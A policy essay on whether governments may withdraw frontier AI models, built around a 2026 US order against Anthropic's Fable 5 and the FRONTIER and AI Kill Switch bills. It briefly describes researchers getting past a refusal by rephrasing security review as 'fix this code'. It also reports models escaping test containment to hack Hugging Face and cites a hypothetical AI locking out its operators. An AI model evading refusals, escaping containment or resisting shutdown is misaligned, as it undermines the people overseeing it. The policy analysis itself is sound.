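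It was also hard to tell when the June emergency ended. A week after the order, Trump said he did not see Anthropic as a security threat and that it had "behaved very responsibly", according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Tells Axios He Doesn’t See Anthropic as US Security Threat* (2026). The controls on Fable 5 lasted another eleven days. He may have meant that the company was not a threat but its model still was, but outsiders had no published finding to check this against.

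### Blocking a model before it does harm

The precautionary argument does not depend on trusting the president. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, made it when Trump signed Executive Order 14409. According to TAG24's *Trump gives government access to powerful AI models with new executive order*, the institute's chief executive, Anthony Aguirre, called the order a step in the right direction but said that voluntary frameworks are not enough, and that the government must have the power "to block the release of systems that pose an unacceptable national security risk". A voluntary scheme works only for developers who choose to take part, and the most reckless developers have the least reason to join.

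Aguirre had explained in April why he thought the danger was close. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI’s President and CEO on Trump’s support for an AI ‘kill switch’* (2026) cites tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, in which Claude Mythos Preview completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that the testers estimated would take human experts 20 hours. Aguirre argued that software safeguards alone will not be enough for much more capable systems, and that chips should have built-in mechanisms to shut a model down. He compared these to the feature that lets an owner disable a lost iPhone, and said his institute had built prototypes. The institute opposes building highly superhuman AI at all, so it sees an off-switch as a minimum.

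The argument assumes that some of the harm would be irreversible. This is most plausible when a model's weights have left the developer's control. It can also be true of a hosted model, because an attacker may steal hospital records or collect enough answers to train a copy before the provider cuts off access.

The best reply is that blocking a model prevents such harm only if the model adds something to what attackers already have. The security experts who signed June's open letter made this point, claiming that AI had been finding bugs and writing working exploits "at superhuman levels since last year" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). If they were right, keeping Fable 5 offline did not keep that ability from anyone. But the reply does not apply to the first model that can do something new and terrible, which is the case Aguirre has in mind. Officials may not recognise that model until they have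 tested it.

### How governments could lose the option of restraint

In August 2026, Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley applied the precautionary argument to the period before a dangerous model exists. His paper, *The Closing Window*, argues for preserving major governments' ability to impose sufficient restrictions if they come to see further frontier development as an unacceptable risk. It does not argue that governments should halt AI development now.

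Under the restraint Barnett has in mind, governments would ban training runs above a set amount of computing power, move all large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, and track where new chips go. They would also restrict research that makes training cheaper, and rival states would verify one another's compliance. People could keep using existing models, provided that none was "catastrophically dangerous". He defines that term broadly, to include any model that could itself cause a catastrophe, substantially help to build such a model, or be modified to do either.

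Barnett identifies fifteen developments that could put this plan out of reach, and rates how hard each would be to reverse:

| How reversible | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Almost impossible | 5 | cheaper training methods; developing or releasing a catastrophically dangerous model |
| Difficult | 6 | chips spreading to places governments cannot track; society coming to depend on AI |
| Reversible | 4 | AI companies' political influence; states refusing inspections |

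The window could close without anyone deciding to close it, because training takes less computing power each year. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 annually. If a model needs 100,000 chips to train today, a developer could train its equivalent in the same time on about 400 chips after five years at the slow rate, or on fewer than 30 after two years at the fast rate. A government can find a data centre with 100,000 chips but is unlikely to find every room with 30. Because the range is so wide, a government can learn little from it about how long it has to act.

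Barnett also thinks a dangerous model leaves governments with fewer options even if its developer never releases it. Training normally leaves copies of the weights on many chips, and the weights of the largest open models take up only about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A government could order the developer to delete the model, but nobody yet knows how to prove to a rival state that every copy is gone. On this view, the power to block releases that Aguirre asked for would come too late for the most dangerous models.

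Barnett argues that delay is dangerous because there is no clear point of no return. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or can tell before training what a model will be able to do. He therefore recommends acting early, since a clear warning may come only when it is too late. But the same uncertainty makes it hard to say when a restriction would be premature. Barnett concedes that current tests often miss important abilities, which makes it difficult to set red lines. If officials don't have to wait for a visible threshold, they can claim at any time that the threshold is near.

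Perhaps for this reason, his own proposals are modest:

- Governments should track existing chips, require location-checking features in new ones, and steer small buyers towards renting computing power from large data centres.
- They should use export controls on manufacturing equipment to keep chip production in few hands.
- They should fund tamper-resistant ways to tell whether chips are training a model or merely running one.
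- They should make developers report capabilities, incidents and chip stockpiles, protect whistleblowers, and consider resident inspectors like those at nuclear plants.
- The United States and China should start exchanging information that could later support a treaty.

These measures would give a government the knowledge and equipment it needs to enforce a restriction, whoever has the legal power to order one, but none of them would take a model off the market. The paper therefore offers good support for building up oversight early, but only indirect support for letting an official withdraw a model on slight evidence.

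Scott Kupor, another vice chair of the administration's Super Intelligence Force, said in October that there is "no magical kill switch", because adversaries would keep advancing the technology if America slowed down, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. Barnett largely agrees that this would happen if a country acted alone, so he wants mutual inspection. He points out that Washington and Moscow accepted intrusive checks on nuclear sites under the START arms treaties despite deep distrust. Kupor's objection is a serious argument against a purely domestic restriction meant to slow AI down, but it matters less when officials want to keep one American model from attackers for a few weeks.

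### Whether a mistaken restriction can be undone

Executive discretion and precaution both become much more attractive if a wrong restriction is easy to reverse. An official choosing between a reversible interruption and an irreversible disaster will restrict a model on fairly slight evidence. The June order offers some evidence that restrictions are easy to reverse, since Fable 5 was back within three weeks. Officials could also loosen the order in stages, starting with access to Mythos for more than 100 American institutions.

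Yet lifting an order does not restore everything it took away. Fortune (2026) argued the day after Fable 5 returned that even temporary export controls had done damage that "cannot be undone". Rozenshtein had noted during the shutdown that the government had reason to settle quickly, because a long ban could shake confidence in the whole American AI industry. The order also took Mythos 5 away from companies that were using it to find weaknesses in their own systems, and attackers who found a flaw first during those two weeks would still know about it after the order was lifted. A regime like Barnett's would last for years, and the harm from medical or scientific work left undone in that time would be larger and harder to see.

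Lifting a restriction also depends on an official being willing to do it. When Lutnick partially cleared Mythos 5 on 26 June, he kept the right to adjust the licence requirements "should circumstances change" and left the remaining requirements in force "until further notice", according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*. Fable 5 came back five days later, but customers could not have known from those terms whether to wait or move to a competitor.

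## The case against a general power to withdraw AI models

Few critics of the June order think the government should have no power over AI models. Some fear that officials will abuse the power, and others object that it limits speech, weakens computer security or adds little to existing law. These objections are independent, and most are better arguments for narrowing the power or giving it to someone else than for having no such power.

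### Punishing critics and favouring rivals

The political objection began before the order against Anthropic, with Executive Order 14409, which lets officials help choose the "trusted partners" who receive new models early. Juan Londono of the Cato Institute called the executive order a step in the right direction, but warned that this discretion could open the door to "weaponization against companies that have any sort of conflict with the administration" (Vigliarolo, 2026, *Trump's AI E-(I)-O could let feds pick winners and losers*). Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission, preferred it to the informal approach it replaced, but thought officials could use its gaps to favour some companies over others.

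The Center for American Progress offers two hypothetical cases. In one, the administration secretly accepts the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election and rejects the Democratic National Committee, so that only one party has the newest model. In the other, the president holds back one company's model while a competitor, perhaps one his family has invested in, releases its own.

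The first case depends on a power to choose between users, since withdrawing the model from everyone would leave both parties without it. Restricting named users disrupts the public less than a full withdrawal, but it gives officials more room to do political favours. The second case requires only a power to withdraw one company's model, a power the Commerce Department used in June.

In *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law*, a Cato Institute commentary written the day after the order, Frazier (2026) objected that the government had singled out one company. He argued that if advanced cyber abilities justified the restriction, the administration should have been sending letters to other developers too. The selectivity doesn't prove bad faith, since an honest official with evidence about only one model might also have written only one letter, but it makes bad faith very hard to detect.

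A competitor could also trigger an order. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took his researchers' findings to the Treasury Secretary, the Commerce Secretary and the National Cyber Director, according to The Next Web's *100 cybersecurity experts say banning Fable 5 hurts defenders more than hackers*. Amazon had invested in Anthropic, but a rival developer with no such stake could go to the same officials, and it would usually have some narrow jailbreak to report.

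There is already some evidence of abuse. A federal judge found that the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic was probably unlawful retaliation for the company's speech, according to TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World’s Most Powerful AI Models?*.

If no legal limit could restrain a vindictive administration, that would be an argument for giving the government no such power. But the Center for American Progress concedes that the June action may have been legitimate, and says Congress may need to let the president restrict models temporarily, subject to disclosure and outside checks. Mike Litvinenko, a technology executive interviewed by TechRound, would instead give the power to a public body with its own technical staff, a clear standard of evidence and court oversight. That would make personal retaliation harder, although the body would still depend on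 the security agencies for much of its evidence.

The best reply to those who oppose any withdrawal power is that a hostile administration has other ways to hurt a company. The Pentagon used procurement law against Anthropic, and OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 when it was merely asked to. Abolishing the withdrawal power would leave both methods in place and remove a protection against models that really are dangerous.

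### Speech and access to information

The free-speech objection can be made on behalf of developers or users. FIRE, a civil-liberties group, makes the developers' case in *Brief of Amici Curiae the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression* (2026), filed in Anthropic's lawsuit over the Pentagon's label. Its co-signers include the Cato Institute and Chamber of Progress, a technology-industry coalition. The groups argue that people at Anthropic shaped what Claude will say and refuse to say, and that these choices express the company's values. On this view, punishing the company until it removes a safeguard is like punishing a publisher until it changes its editorial position.

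The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, whereas the Commerce Department was worried about a safeguard that had failed. The free-speech argument is therefore weaker against the June order. It becomes stronger if officials make a model's return conditional on what it says about politics. The Center for American Progress says it is easy to imagine the administration secretly making such demands, and cites an earlier executive order against "woke AI". A company losing customers every day would have good reason to give in and keep quiet.

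The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that also signed the brief, makes the users' version of the argument. It argues that free expression now requires access to tools like these, and that keeping the best ones from the public threatens people's rights without making them safer. EFF fought export controls on encryption software in the 1990s, helping to establish that the US Constitution protects code as speech, and it sees restrictions on AI models as a similar overreach. Current export rules already exempt some widely disseminated software, and the Harvard Law Review essay links this exemption to the same value of free access to information.

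The comparison with encryption has limits. A model can write a working attack on a particular computer system as well as explain ideas, and officials can object to the attack without objecting to any idea. Anthropic's other models also stayed online in June, so its customers lost a better tool but could still express themselves.

A frontier model has many uses, and withdrawing it over a cybersecurity flaw also takes it from novelists and students who would never ask it for an exploit. That is a good reason to restrict only the dangerous function where possible, and to forbid officials from bargaining over viewpoints. EFF itself accepts that real cybersecurity risks may justify limited regulation if the rules are rational and evenhanded.

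### What defenders lose when a model goes offline

On Sunday 14 June, two days after the order, Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised an open letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross. The letter was titled "On Transparent AI Cyber Protections", according to SC Media's *100-plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access*. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that nearly 150 security leaders had signed it by the Tuesday.

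The letter's signatories accepted that the Mythos models were "quite good" at finding flaws and turning them into weapons, but said they were "not uniquely good" at it. Many of them regularly used other models for the same work. They put Chinese models only months behind the best American ones, and thought China's government probably had better ones in private (Ortutay, 2026, *Cybersecurity executives urge the Trump administration to ease restrictions on Anthropic*). On this view, the order deprived American defenders of their best tools while doing very little to hinder attackers. The signatories asked the government to lift the order and commit to an open, scientific way of assessing AI risks. They disagreed about whether AI should be regulated at all, but agreed that any controls should come from scientific evaluation and democratic rule-making (iTnews, *Security leaders say lift export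 controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models*).

One signatory, Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security, had seen the evidence. Anthropic asked her to assess the research paper behind the order before the government acted. By her account, the researchers collected open-source code with known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. When they asked Fable 5 to review the code for security issues, it refused. They then asked the models to "fix this code" and used a manual process of several steps to turn the results into scripts that tested the repairs.

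Moussouris concluded that nobody could remove this ability without making the models worse at fixing bugs. The extra false alarms from Anthropic's new classifier partly support this conclusion.

The harm to defenders may also reach people outside security firms. AI Village, a group that has run public tests of AI safeguards at the hacker conference DEF CON, helped draft the letter. The group's *On Fable and Export Controls* (2026) explains that attackers are exploiting newly reported flaws faster and faster, and that many independent and open-source developers use AI coding agents to keep up. Many of these developers are not American, but Americans depend on the software they maintain.

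The signatories' case has some tension in it, because if other models are nearly as good, defenders could have switched to them too, and the order hurt them less than the letter suggests. Edgard Capdevielle, chief executive of the security firm Nozomi Networks, gave SC Media a partial answer, which is that policy binds defenders but not attackers. A hospital may forbid its staff to run its code through a Chinese model, while a criminal can use any model that works.

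Stamos also says, in Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), that only the Mythos models could turn demonstrations of a flaw into fully autonomous attacks. The comparison with cheaper models is therefore more convincing for Fable 5 than for Mythos 5, which the order also withdrew. But Anthropic had already limited Mythos 5 to vetted partners, so the order mainly affected the public by removing Fable 5, the weaker model.

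The letter supports requiring officials, before they withdraw a model, to compare what attackers and defenders would each lose. It also supports letting vetted defenders keep access, as the Commerce Department did when it returned Mythos 5 to selected American organisations first. The letter's argument would fail if a model gave attackers something new, but officials could then close public access and still let defenders use the model to find and repair flaws.

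### Whether a shutdown mechanism is itself a target

Another security objection concerns the technical means of shutting a model down. In July 2026, US Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to maintain the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order developers to use it, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026).

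CyberScoop's *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes* compares this requirement to the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip that the National Security Agency developed in 1993 with built-in access for the government. The next year, researchers found a flaw that let others exploit that access. The article argues that if power grids, banks and water systems come to rely on AI agents, an attacker who took control of the off-switch could disrupt all of them.

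*An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), a Washington Examiner article by lawyers and technologists, expresses the same fear. It describes a rogue AI that disables air traffic control and changes the passwords on its own servers to lock out the people trying to stop it. The article argues that such stories are a poor basis for policy and favors rigorous testing, security by design and resilience. In that scenario, a kill switch that relied on the developer's passwords would also fail, because the system would have changed them.

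But companies that host their own models can already switch them off, as Anthropic did in June. Ramel (2026) notes in *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, AI Kill Switch Bill Was Introduced* that AI companies already rely on internal safeguards and access controls, so the bill would turn an existing practice into a legal duty. According to DW, the company itself would disable or slow a number of technical processes under the bill. The Clipper Chip, by contrast, gave the government its own means of access. Another difference, which CyberScoop acknowledges, is that the chip put private messages at risk, whereas a shutdown switch affects whether a service is available.

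The security objection is much stronger if a law requires remote switches in copies that run on customers' own machines, because those switches would give attackers a new target. A law can let officials order a hosted model offline without anyone having to build a new switch. The objection is therefore mainly a reason to be careful about which mechanisms the law requires.

The legal power to withdraw models could itself put off foreign customers. CyberScoop questions whether any foreign government would want to run American AI agents if a remote kill switch is always ready, and says Europe is already developing alternatives. The June order gives this worry some basis, because it cut off every foreign user at once. Narrower orders and protection for allied users would help, but only if foreign buyers trusted Washington to keep to them.

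### Prosecution and liability instead of withdrawal

The last objection is that existing remedies can deal with the danger with less disruption. Someone who uses an AI model to break into a hospital network commits a crime, as any other hacker does. Executive Order 14409 gives priority to prosecuting AI-enabled cyberattacks (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*). According to Linklaters' *New U.S. AI Executive Order Favors Tech Innovation While Prioritizing Security*, the relevant laws include existing statutes on wire fraud and identity fraud. The provider can also close the offender's account without affecting anyone else. If victims can sue a careless developer, the developer has a financial reason to fix its safeguards before anything goes wrong.

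Withdrawing a model is a blunt measure by comparison. The economist Tyler Cowen, who sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Board, wrote in *A Dangerous Turn in AI* that such a move could cripple AI progress in the United States and around the world. The nineteen-day shutdown did not cripple progress, but regular use of such orders would be far more harmful.

Opponents of withdrawal disagree about what should replace it. CyberScoop favours clear rules on liability, stronger security requirements and compulsory red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. The libertarian magazine Reason opposes the AI LEAD Act, a bill that would make developers of "unreasonably dangerous" AI strictly liable, so victims would not have to prove carelessness. Reason argues that strict liability would have discouraged the experiments that led to AlphaFold, a system that predicts protein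 structures. Anyone who rejects both withdrawal and strong liability has to rely heavily on criminal law.

Criminal law works poorly against hackers in countries that won't extradite them, and worse against foreign governments. It would also be hard to police individual criminals' use of AI without some way to "surveil and control everyone's use", Ranjith Raghunath of the firm CX Data Labs told TechRound. A civil-liberties group that opposes withdrawing models may object even more strongly to such surveillance and control.

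Sometimes there may be no criminal user to pursue. In July, OpenAI's models broke out of containment during internal tests and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to MacKenzie's *ARI Applauds Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Act*, a statement from an advocacy group that supports the bill. In his office's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), Rep. Ted Lieu cited unauthorised hacks by the models themselves as a reason to act. But CyberScoop notes that the bill's draft text exempts incidents during red-teaming and other structured testing, so it might not cover such a breach.

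Withdrawal is hardest to replace when other measures would be too slow. Suppose a hosted model can be used to attack hospital equipment in a way no other model can, and someone posts a universal jailbreak online. The company closes the accounts it catches, but the attackers open new ones. A fix will take two weeks, and the chief executive, who thinks the danger is exaggerated, refuses to take the model down. Prosecutions and lawsuits would come after patients had been hurt. If the company can't switch off the dangerous function separately, only withdrawing the model would stop the attacks in time.

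This case shows that existing remedies are not always enough, but it supports only a power of last resort. On the public evidence, Fable 5 didn't meet the conditions for using such a power in June, because the known jailbreak was narrow and other models could do the same work.

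## The case for a power with limits written in law

Many people who accept that a government must sometimes take a model away from its users want Congress to decide beforehand how it may do so, for safety as well as legal reasons. In June the Commerce Department used an export law to deal with a failed safeguard, and a court might strike down an order like that when it was most needed. A developer that knows the rules can also prepare for them, for instance by building a way to switch off one function of a model while leaving the rest running. The chief executive of the company that lost its models in June supports such a law.

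### Amodei's proposal and Anthropic's framework

Dario Amodei published his proposal, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, on 10 June 2026, the day after Fable 5 launched and two days before the order. He compares frontier models to cars, aircraft and drugs, which a modern economy needs but which can kill many people if their makers are careless. He would model the rules on those of the Federal Aviation Administration. A qualified third party would have to test every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three. If the tests showed an unacceptable risk, the government could block the model's release or reverse it. He would limit this power to those four risks and wants protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

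Amodei had previously asked for less. Anthropic supported transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois because it thought stricter rules written before the dangers were clear would burden companies and miss the real risks. Amodei writes that the risks are now clearly here, and his main example is Mythos Preview.

The details are in a framework that Anthropic (2026) published with the essay. It covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ computing operations and that either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. On the power to block a model, Anthropic offers a list of options and admits that it is less sure of some parts than others. In the most restrained version, the agency in charge could not act on its own view of the risk. It would have to show one of four violations:

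- the developer has not completed and published the required reports and evaluations;
- the outside evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest;
- the evaluator did not get enough time or access;
- the developer's own risk assessment or the outside evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophic harm, even with the safeguards working.

The agency would then have to sue for a remedy, which could be fines, a ban on releasing further models, or, in extreme cases, limits on a model already in use. If a catastrophe were imminent, the agency could restrict the model before suing, but the restriction would end after a set period unless a court upheld it. According to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a summary with the same title as the essay, fines would rise with repeated violations and with the company's worldwide revenue.

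Under these rules, Amazon's report alone could not have taken Fable 5 offline. Evaluators may have no financial interest in the developer, which rules out an investor like Amazon, so the agency would have needed an independent evaluator to confirm the finding. This keeps the agency from acting solely on tips from investors and competitors, but it would also leave the agency unable to act if the evaluator missed a danger that the NSA knew about. Because Anthropic presents the limits as separate options, a legislature worried about this could let the agency use its own judgment and still require it to go to court.

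Anthropic has a stake in the rules that govern it. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) expected critics to accuse the company of seeking strict rules to lock in its own dominance, and noted that the company's ideas went far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington. The size thresholds weaken the accusation because start-ups below them are exempt, although a growing company would have to start paying for evaluations just as it became a serious competitor. OpenAI had published a milder plan eight days earlier. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the evaluator in that plan cannot block a release.

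### Conditions from two think tanks

The Atlantic Council wrote its proposals after Fable 5 became available again, with June's failings in mind. It wants the Commerce Department to publish criteria for restricting a model and Congress to then write them into law, because a later administration can undo an executive measure as easily as this one made it. The criteria would cover which abilities lead to a review, how severe a flaw must be to count as an emergency rather than a bug to patch, how much notice a company gets, and how it can appeal.

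It would also separate the people who evaluate a model from the people who restrict it. CAISI would do the evaluation, and the bureau that runs export controls could act only on a written finding from CAISI. This separation would have mattered in June if CAISI's testers already held the favorable view of the safeguards that Anthropic says they held two weeks later. However, CAISI is short of money and has no confirmed director. The Atlantic Council also sees a risk that companies will stop sharing information with CAISI if that information can lead to a restriction, so it would not base the threshold for review on information that companies volunteer.

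The Atlantic Council proposes that, in an emergency, the executive make a written finding of broad, ongoing harm before suspending public access to a model. The House and Senate commerce and intelligence committees would receive the finding within 48 hours, and the suspension would expire after 30 days unless officials renewed it on new evidence. Sanctions law and foreign-investment law already use written findings and notices to Congress, so officials know how to produce them.

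The Center for American Progress accepts a temporary power subject to disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override, but leaves more of the detail to Congress. Most usefully, it adds that these safeguards should apply whatever legal authority an administration relies on. Otherwise, Congress could write a careful procedure for AI emergencies and officials could bypass it by continuing to send letters under export law.

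### How an order would begin under the FRONTIER Act

Two bills from July 2026, which the Center for American Progress calls "early attempts", would create an emergency power by statute. Rep. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced one of them, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. The bill, H.R. 9925, has five original cosponsors, including Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). It grew out of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released on 4 June (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*, 2026). News coverage concentrated on the audits and transparency reports the bill would require from developers (e.g. Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight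 bill introduced in House*, 2026). The emergency power is in section 8 (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

Under section 8, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", a term the bill ties to mass casualties or more than $1 billion in property damage. An order could cover the model's development, its release or its use inside the company. It could apply only to certain people, purposes or channels of access, or only while a named safeguard is missing.

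The Secretary would start with a provisional order, which would require only a preliminary determination. Before issuing it, he would normally have to notify the developer, hear its side and give it a chance to fix the problem. He could skip these steps if the danger left no time for them, but he would have to explain why in writing and offer the chance to fix the problem promptly afterwards. The order would take effect as soon as the developer received it.

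Every order would have to name the model, describe with "reasonable particularity" what makes it dangerous, set a timetable for compliance and list the conditions for lifting the restriction. If the developer could fix the danger, the order would have to describe how. The June letter gave no such details. If a company learned on the first evening which behaviour officials feared and what would satisfy them, it could start work on a new classifier that night. These requirements may be the bill's most practical protection, because they could shorten a shutdown without anyone going to court.

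Section 8 gives the public less. The Secretary would have to publish final orders, renewals and decisions to lift an order, with redactions where necessary, but not provisional orders. The public might learn of a provisional order only from the developer, as happened in June. Four congressional committees would receive a copy within three days, along with the preliminary basis for the order. If the Secretary had not warned the developer, the committees would also receive his reasons.

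### The hearing and the final order

A developer would have 10 days from receiving a provisional order to ask for a hearing. The Secretary would then have 30 days to hold it and decide. He would have to hand over everything he relied on and show that "adequate evidence" supports the order, a standard the bill does not define. Section 8 makes no exception for classified material at the hearing, so an official with secret intelligence about a foreign hacking group would have to show it to the company or rely on other evidence. The drafters may have intended this result, but the executive would probably oppose it.

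The Secretary would also choose the hearing officer. He would have to consult the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who is responsible for technical oversight, but he appoints the Under Secretary and would not have to follow the advice. This differs greatly from the Atlantic Council's separation of testers and enforcers. Until a case reaches court, the Secretary would issue the order, judge the challenge to it and decide whether to lift it.

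A provisional order would lapse after 45 days, or seven days after the hearing decision if the developer had asked for a hearing and that date came sooner. The Secretary could not issue a second provisional order on the same facts. To keep the restriction going, he would have to issue a final order before the provisional one lapsed, but only after the hearing was decided or the time to request one had run out. He would also have to make the full finding in writing, with the facts and his main reasons.

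The written finding must include a technical assessment only if the Secretary has published methods that bear on the question, so a Secretary who publishes none doesn't need an assessment. The rule should probably bar any final order until the methods are public.

A final order would last 90 days. The Secretary could renew it any number of times, for up to 90 days each time, but each renewal would require a new finding based on current facts. He would have to lift any order, provisional or final, once its conditions were met or the imminent danger was gone. A developer could ask him to do so at any time, and he would have to answer within 14 days. Under these rules, the government would have to justify a long restriction, although the same official who made the first finding would make all the later ones.

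### The June shutdown on the FRONTIER Act's clock

Suppose the bill had been law in June, and suppose the Fable 5 jailbreak had met its trigger, which is doubtful. The Secretary serves a provisional order on 12 June, and the developer takes the full ten days to ask for a hearing.

| Day | Step under the bill | Date | What happened in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The provisional order takes effect | 12 June | Anthropic takes both models offline |
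| 3 | Deadline for notifying Congress | 15 June | |
| 10 | Last day to request a hearing | 22 June | |
| 14 | Deadline for answering a request, made on day 0, to lift the order | 26 June | Lutnick partly clears Mythos 5 |
| 19 | | 1 July | Fable 5 returns |
| 40 | Deadline for the hearing decision | 22 July | |
| 45 | The provisional order lapses unless a final order has replaced it | 27 July | |
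| 135 | A final order issued on day 45 lapses unless renewed | 25 October | |

Fable 5 would have been back three weeks before the deadline for the hearing decision. Asking for a hearing on the first day would have brought that deadline forward only to 12 July, still eleven days too late. The Secretary could decide faster than the bill requires, but the developer could not force him to. Neither the bill's expiry dates nor the Atlantic Council's 30-day limit would have shortened the June shutdown.

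The courts would not have helped either. Subsection (k) of the FRONTIER Act bars any court from reviewing or suspending a provisional order until the Secretary has issued a final one, with an exception for some constitutional claims. After that, the federal district court in Washington could examine both orders. But if the Secretary lifts a provisional order on day 18, or lets it lapse on day 45, no final order is issued and ordinary court review never becomes available. An order as long as June's could therefore end without any judge considering whether the evidence supported it.

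This gives the Secretary some bad incentives. He could take a model offline on a preliminary determination, use the company's losses to extract promises about future models, and lift the order before a court could review it. In June, after eighteen days of controls, Anthropic accepted conditions that covered future models. The ban on repeated provisional orders would stop him from doing this twice on the same facts, but each newly discovered jailbreak might count as a new fact.

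The need to act quickly is a reasonable argument for delaying court review by a few days, but a weaker one for delaying it by six weeks. Congress could keep the 45-day limit and still let a court hear an urgent challenge after the first week.

### Which constitutional claims could go to court early

The exception, in subsection (k)(7), preserves claims that section 8 itself, or the Secretary's structure or authority under the Act, violates the Constitution. A developer could therefore go to court on the first day and argue that Congress may not let an official close a business for 45 days before a judge can look at the evidence. If the court agreed, it could suspend the provisional order.

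Most of what Anthropic would have wanted to argue in June falls outside those words. The exception does not cover a claim that the jailbreak was trivial, that other models could do the same things, or that officials ignored a simple fix. It does not clearly cover retaliation either, because a company that says officials punished it for its political views is challenging one order, and the exception covers challenges to the law. The company's lawyers could argue that the section is unconstitutional as applied to their client, and a judge might accept that this fits the exception. Until a judge did, a company facing a retaliatory order would not know whether it could get to court before day 45.

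If the developer sued over a final order, the court would have to set a timetable within ten days of the suit and move as fast as possible, but the bill sets no deadline for a ruling. The order would stay in force during the case unless the court suspended it. The judge could overturn it only if it was arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. Under that test, judges ask whether the official had the power to act and gave sensible reasons, without deciding the technical question afresh. Either side would then have 30 days to appeal to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

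### Penalties and a ban on other routes

The civil penalty for defying an order is up to $10 million per violation. Each day counts separately, so a company that kept a suspended model online for nineteen days could owe up to $190 million. Anyone who wilfully broke an order, or directed others to break it, could face up to ten years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million per violation. The Attorney General could also ask the Washington district court to enforce a provisional order from the first day, including during the weeks when the developer could not ask that court to review it. The court would have to compel compliance if it found that someone had broken the order or was about to.

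In exchange, section 8 would make this procedure the only way for any federal official, "including the President", to limit a developer's model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. Any other action on that ground would be unenforceable, and the developer could sue at once to stop it. This meets much of the Center for American Progress's demand that the safeguards apply whatever authority an administration uses. The clause covers any action with the "purpose or effect" of limiting a model, so it might cover a request like the one OpenAI received before it launched GPT-5.6, though a company that has agreed to a request has little reason to sue.

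Developers would probably try to use this clause to get around the 45-day wait. A company that received a provisional order without the required notice could argue that the order was not "in accordance with" section 8, and that the company could therefore sue immediately. The government would answer that subsection (k) allows only constitutional claims at that stage. The text better supports the government's reading, but Congress could settle the question with one sentence.

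A wider gap is that the ban covers only actions based on an imminent catastrophic risk. The June letter cited diversion to foreign military intelligence, and officials could argue that section 8 does not cover an order issued on such a ground. They would then face fewer safeguards if they claimed a smaller danger. They could still use an export letter to withdraw a model with a minor flaw, without the hearing and expiry date required for a model that might kill thousands. To close this gap, Congress would have to apply the procedure to every federal order that withdraws a model for safety or security reasons, perhaps with lighter rules for smaller cases.

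The ban would not stop California either, because it binds only federal officials. A separate part of the bill overrides state rules on transparency, auditing and incident reporting for frontier developers, but it does not list emergency shutdowns. If California enacts the power its governor has proposed, a developer could get the Commerce Department's restriction on its model lifted and still face an order from the state.

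### The AI Kill Switch Act

Lieu and Moran's bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), is shorter and puts a different department in charge. The Secretary of Homeland Security would act through the director of CISA, the cyber-defence agency, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The Secretary of Homeland Security would have to determine that a serious incident had already occurred, so a warning of one would not be enough.

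The Secretary could then order the company to take action "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. The order could require it to suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, cut off users, or shut the system down. Another part of the bill requires the department to consider milder measures, such as slowing a model, disabling one ability or moving customers to an earlier version, when it writes rules on what companies must be able to do. It must also consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure, which could happen if a hospital or a power company relies on the model.

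The company would have to preserve the model's weights and records, tell its users about the order as far as practicable, and confirm that it had complied. The department would then check this confirmation. Because users would be notified, an order would be harder to keep secret than one under the FRONTIER Act. The Secretary would also report to Congress, but the bill sets no deadline.

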